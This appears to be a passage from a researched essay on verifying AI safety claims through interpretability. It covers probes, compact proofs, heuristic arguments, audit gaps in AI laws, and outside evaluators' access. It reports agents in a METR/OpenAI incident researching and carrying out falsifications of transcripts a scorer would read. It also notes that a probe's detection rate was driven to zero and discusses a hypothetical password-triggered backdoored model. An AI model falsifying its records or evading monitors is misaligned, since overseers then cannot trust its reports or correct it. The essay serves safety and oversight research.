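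Neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page report contains the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's researchers couldn't either. As far as these reports show, internal readings didn't change anyone's understanding of the incident.

Investigators wouldn't have needed a recording of the activations, because with a model's weights and an accurate transcript they can recompute them by running the text through the model again. But an altered transcript would produce different activations from those in the original run, and the transcripts here were in some doubt. The agents believed a scorer would read them and researched how to edit or fake them. Henry reports that METR found small-scale falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out that it had missed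 more skilful ones.

A probe running during the incident would have avoided that problem, though nobody knows whether it would have raised an alarm. Henry, who builds such probes, hasn't shown that they work on agents that know about them. He cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which a probe's detection rate fell to zero, although the attackers needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. Written reasoning, which is easier to monitor, might have been enough. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor it would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but that system wasn't running at the time.

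In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with this claim as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. But it called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

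The low estimate therefore depended mainly on what the models couldn't do, a reason that will weaken as they improve, rather than on evidence that they had good aims, which internal readings would need to supply. METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

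## How far can a claim about internals be proved, or checked by an outsider?

METR's reviewers had to take a lot on trust, because they based their judgement in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) solely on a report that Anthropic had written. A mathematical proof would need much less trust, because anyone can check its steps. Researchers have produced such proofs for very small networks.

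### Proving that a network picks the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy. Each proof combines a program that computes a percentage from a transformer's weights with an argument that the transformer's true accuracy can't be lower than that percentage.

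The most obvious proof is to run the network on every possible list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million, which is manageable. With twenty numbers there would be about 10³⁶, which is too many to run. A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works.

In a simplified example, suppose a network gives each number in the list a weight, adds up the weights of any repeats, and outputs the number with the largest total. If every number gets at least ten times the weight of the number just below it, the largest number in a list always has the largest total. Even if the other three numbers are all the same, their combined weight is at most three-tenths of its weight. Proving that the network is always right therefore takes 63 comparisons between neighbouring numbers instead of 16.8 million runs. The trained transformers work in roughly this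 way, with attention supplying the weights.

Suppose one comparison fails, because 41 gets only 2.5 times the weight of 40. The argument still covers every list whose largest number isn't 41. Even if we count all 285,935 lists whose largest number is 41 as possible mistakes, we have proved an accuracy of at least 98.3%. We could check those lists one by one in a longer proof, and show that the network fails only on the four lists, out of 16.8 million, that contain one 41 and three 40s.

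Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found a similar trade-off between the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. Proof is therefore an unusually demanding test of an explanation, because a wrong account of a mechanism is unlikely to produce a proof that is both short and tight. By comparison, a written description of a feature can score well even on a random network.

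### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to a proof is the part of a network that nobody can explain. In the example, the largest number has at least 77% of the total weight and the others together have at most 23%, so its lead is at least 54 points. Suppose the network also has 100 small, unexplained terms, each of which can change the lead by up to 1 point in either direction. In the worst case they reduce it by 100 points, which is more than the 54 points guaranteed, so the proof fails.

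If those terms were independent and averaged zero, the chance that they would reduce the lead by more than 54 points would be less than one in a million. But a proof can't assume that they are independent. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of errors with no known structure as a key challenge for their approach.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, is willing to give up certainty and assume that quantities are independent until someone points out a connection. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes "heuristic arguments", which produce an estimate from this assumption and revise it as connections are pointed out. Applied to a neural network, a heuristic argument gives a mechanistic estimate, such as a figure for the network's accuracy that comes from its structure rather than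 from running it on sample inputs. ARC aims for such estimates to be at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation.

Mechanistic estimates would be most valuable for behaviour too rare to appear in tests. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton compared ways of estimating how often small transformers produce a given rare token. One method extrapolated from the networks' internal values on ordinary inputs. The other searched for inputs that produce the token, then corrected for having searched. Both did better than random sampling, and the search did best. But searching may not help with a rule like Model C's, which turns off refusal when a prompt contains a password, because the search may never find the password.

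This work involves tiny networks. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach behind compact proofs to the MLP layer of a network that does modular arithmetic. In January 2026 ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of networks it described as uninterpreted, although each has fewer than 1,500 parameters.

### What the theorem would have to say

A proof covers only the property and the inputs named in the theorem. The 98.3% bound assumes that all lists are equally likely, so it holds even though someone who always entered 41, 40, 40 and 40 would always get the wrong answer.

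Nobody knows how to write "this model has no hidden objective" as a theorem. Researchers could instead try to prove that the model sabotages its user's code on fewer than one in a million prompts drawn from a distribution D. They would need a definition of sabotage that a program could apply, and D would have to include the situations the model will meet after release. Even then, the proof would not rule out a hidden objective, because the model could have one and rarely find a reason to act on it.

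A theorem about activations could be precise without those definitions. An example would be a theorem that a deception probe's score stays below its threshold on every prompt of up to 1,000 tokens. Its relevance to deception would still depend on what the probe detects.

### Do laws already require this evidence?

Regulators generally require tests and documents, not mathematical proofs. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that this evidence can't support some of the claims that AI laws and standards now involve. They call a safety claim "fragile", though it may still be true, if an independent party can't reproducibly check it under comparable conditions or if the claim is stronger than the evidence justifies.

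Researchers examined 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks. For each one, they compared the access to a model that evaluators would need to produce the evidence it accepts with the access that independent evaluators usually get, and called the difference the audit gap. By their ratings, the gap is red (current tools can't close it) for three of the 21: California's SB-53, its vetoed predecessor SB-1047, and the EU AI Act's articles 14, 16 and 43. Another 16 are amber, meaning that better access could partly close the gap. Singapore's AI Verify is partly green, because it mostly covers properties that ordinary tests can measure, such as bias. A UN resolution has no rating.

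These ratings don't quite follow the definition. SB-53 accepts test results and documents, and some outside evaluators already get both, so there should be little or no gap. Seth and Sankarapu rate SB-53 red because they think such evidence can't establish what the law presupposes. Article 55 of the EU AI Act has the same access entry but is rated amber. The ratings therefore depend heavily on how you interpret each law.

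Seth and Sankarapu's interpretation of SB-53 is debatable. The law requires developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk and to report critical incidents, generally within 15 days. They take this to involve a claim that the model has no hidden objectives, though they describe that claim as an implicit assumption. The enacted law also allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, although they write that it dropped the civil penalties proposed in SB-1047.

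Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "correctly interpret" its output. Seth and Sankarapu object that a saliency map could technically satisfy this without showing how the system works. But people can often interpret an output correctly without knowing the mechanism, as a doctor can with a scanner's alarm if she knows that 30% of its alarms are false. The duties in Article 55 are mostly procedural. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce those risks.

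Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary text, and Article 14 wasn't one of them. They also concede that the gap may be partly deliberate, because many of these instruments require a documented process rather than proof of an outcome. Their warning still applies to anyone who treats a legally adequate safety report as evidence that a model has no hidden aims.

### Is internal evidence needed to show absence?

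Seth and Sankarapu rate behavioural evidence "insufficient" and mechanistic evidence "needed" for claims that a model has no hidden objective or isn't deceptive. Both work at Lexsi Labs, which develops interpretability tools, so they have a commercial interest in regulators agreeing.

The first rating is right if the only evidence is behaviour on tests that a model might recognise, since these tests can't distinguish Model A from Model B. But the missing evidence doesn't have to come from the model's internals. Auditors can search the training data. Developers can also show that a model isn't capable of causing a particular harm, or limit what it could do if it tried.

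Seth and Sankarapu reply that such limits reduce the risk without establishing what the model is like. That is true, but the main reason to care about hidden objectives is to prevent catastrophic harm, and a regulator may be able to do that without ruling them out. If a regulator does require proof that a model has no hidden objectives, internal evidence may be necessary, but no current method is sufficient. Seth and Sankarapu agree that interpretability isn't mature enough to provide this proof by itself.

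Some of the results they cite also support their case less strongly than they suggest. In Anthropic's auditing game, the successful teams also had the training data. In AuditBench, black-box tools did best. They also rely on the original scores of a deception probe that did much worse when Natarajan and colleagues rebuilt it for another model.

### A pilot that Model C would pass

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot to find out what internal evidence can add. A developer would make a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making bioweapons, and support it with three kinds of evidence besides the usual refusal rates:

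1. A linear probe predicts whether a prompt calls for the behaviour, with an AUROC of at least 0.95.
2. Activation patching identifies components whose removal reduces refusals by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
3. A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during that training.

An independent body would set minimum thresholds for the evidence in advance. An outside verifier would then rerun the analyses in a secure enclave (protected hardware that keeps the weights hidden) and publish the result even if the evidence didn't hold up. Fixed thresholds and published failures would make it harder to select flattering results.

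But Model C could pass. It has a unit, h, that detects harmful requests perfectly. Setting h to zero stops the model refusing, and h could easily have emerged during safety training. All three kinds of evidence would then support the claim that C refuses harmful requests, although it answers any that contain the password. The evidence would correctly identify how C refuses but wouldn't reveal this exception.

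The pilot also requires a claim that the verifier can test on held-out prompts, such as "reliably refuses". This excludes claims like "has no hidden objective", the type that was supposed to require internal evidence.

The protocol also lacks a computational null and a text-only baseline, so a probe could pass the 0.95 threshold by detecting only what is obvious from the text. Seth and Sankarapu hope that agreement between three kinds of evidence will compensate for the weaknesses of each, but it will help less if all three depend on the same unrepresentative prompts. They accept that a probe can give reproducible results without being the correct explanation. If the pilot fails, they think governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

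### What outsiders get to see

Outside evaluators usually get less access than this pilot would need. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches them to terms in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't define the word.

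| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Matching term in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box, such as output probabilities or some activations | Substantial | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box, including activations, gradients and fine-tuning | Comprehensive | "More innovative" |

If that matching is right, a developer could follow best practice under the code without letting an evaluator see any activations. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates or low-risk models, and AL3 for models much more capable than their predecessors.

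Lack of time can restrict outside evaluators as much as lack of access. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in which Anthropic's own researchers used steering to suppress the suspicion that it was being tested. A team that had to build and check its own probes could easily need longer.

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels by how much confidence they justify, rather than by access alone. At the lowest level, which they described in January 2026 as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. The top two levels weren't yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. They could then establish that it had reported its probe results honestly, but the company might still have misinterpreted those results.

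In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

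These terms are a big change from working with a single report. Two days before the announcement, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they were worried about trade secrets. But Сизов's account of the new terms doesn't mention weights or activations, and the categories open to redaction include information about model architecture. A full description of a probe would include the layer it reads and the number of activations there, so METR might be able to check a probe without being allowed to publish enough for others to repeat the check.

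Redactions have already limited what outsiders can check in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about the speed of AI research rather than model internals. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions affected important evidence.

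A House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information because the information was commercially sensitive. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee therefore had to trust METR, which had been able to examine the evidence.

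### What a repeatable check would require

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators working inside AI companies should be able to see or how they should report it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises the more basic problem that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify. Access also doesn't guarantee a good test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, considers expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access.

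Suppose a developer claims that its model recognised a safety test in fewer than 5% of runs, based on an internal reading. For an outsider to repeat the check, they would need:

- a definition of "recognised", and a threshold chosen before anyone saw the results
- the model's weights, or a secure way to run analyses on them, with a digital fingerprint to confirm that they match the released model
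- the exact version of the tool, including its own weights, the layer it reads and the instructions for any model that grades its output
- the original transcripts, plus held-out cases that the outsider chose
- computational nulls, and a text-only reader given the same transcripts
- the tool's error rates on models known to have the property and on models known to lack it
- a record of the other layers, prompts and settings that the developer tried.

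The error rates are the hardest item to supply for evaluation awareness. Without them, an outsider could reproduce the 5% figure and still not know how many cases the tool missed.

Secure enclaves could let outsiders run an analysis without seeing the weights. Seth and Sankarapu think enclaves are already practical for probes and smaller patching experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for full activation patching on models with more than 405 billion. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, could in principle show that particular weights produced a particular probe score, without revealing those weights. Charnock and colleagues expect such tools will need to become more efficient before developers can use them reliably at scale. Such a proof would show that the developer hadn't made up the score, but not that the score measured evaluation awareness.

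Outsiders can already do much of this checking on open models, as both Dingeto and Lek's team did when they tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs). To repeat the study of unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6 in the same way, anyone outside Anthropic would need access to that model, its NLA and the transcripts.
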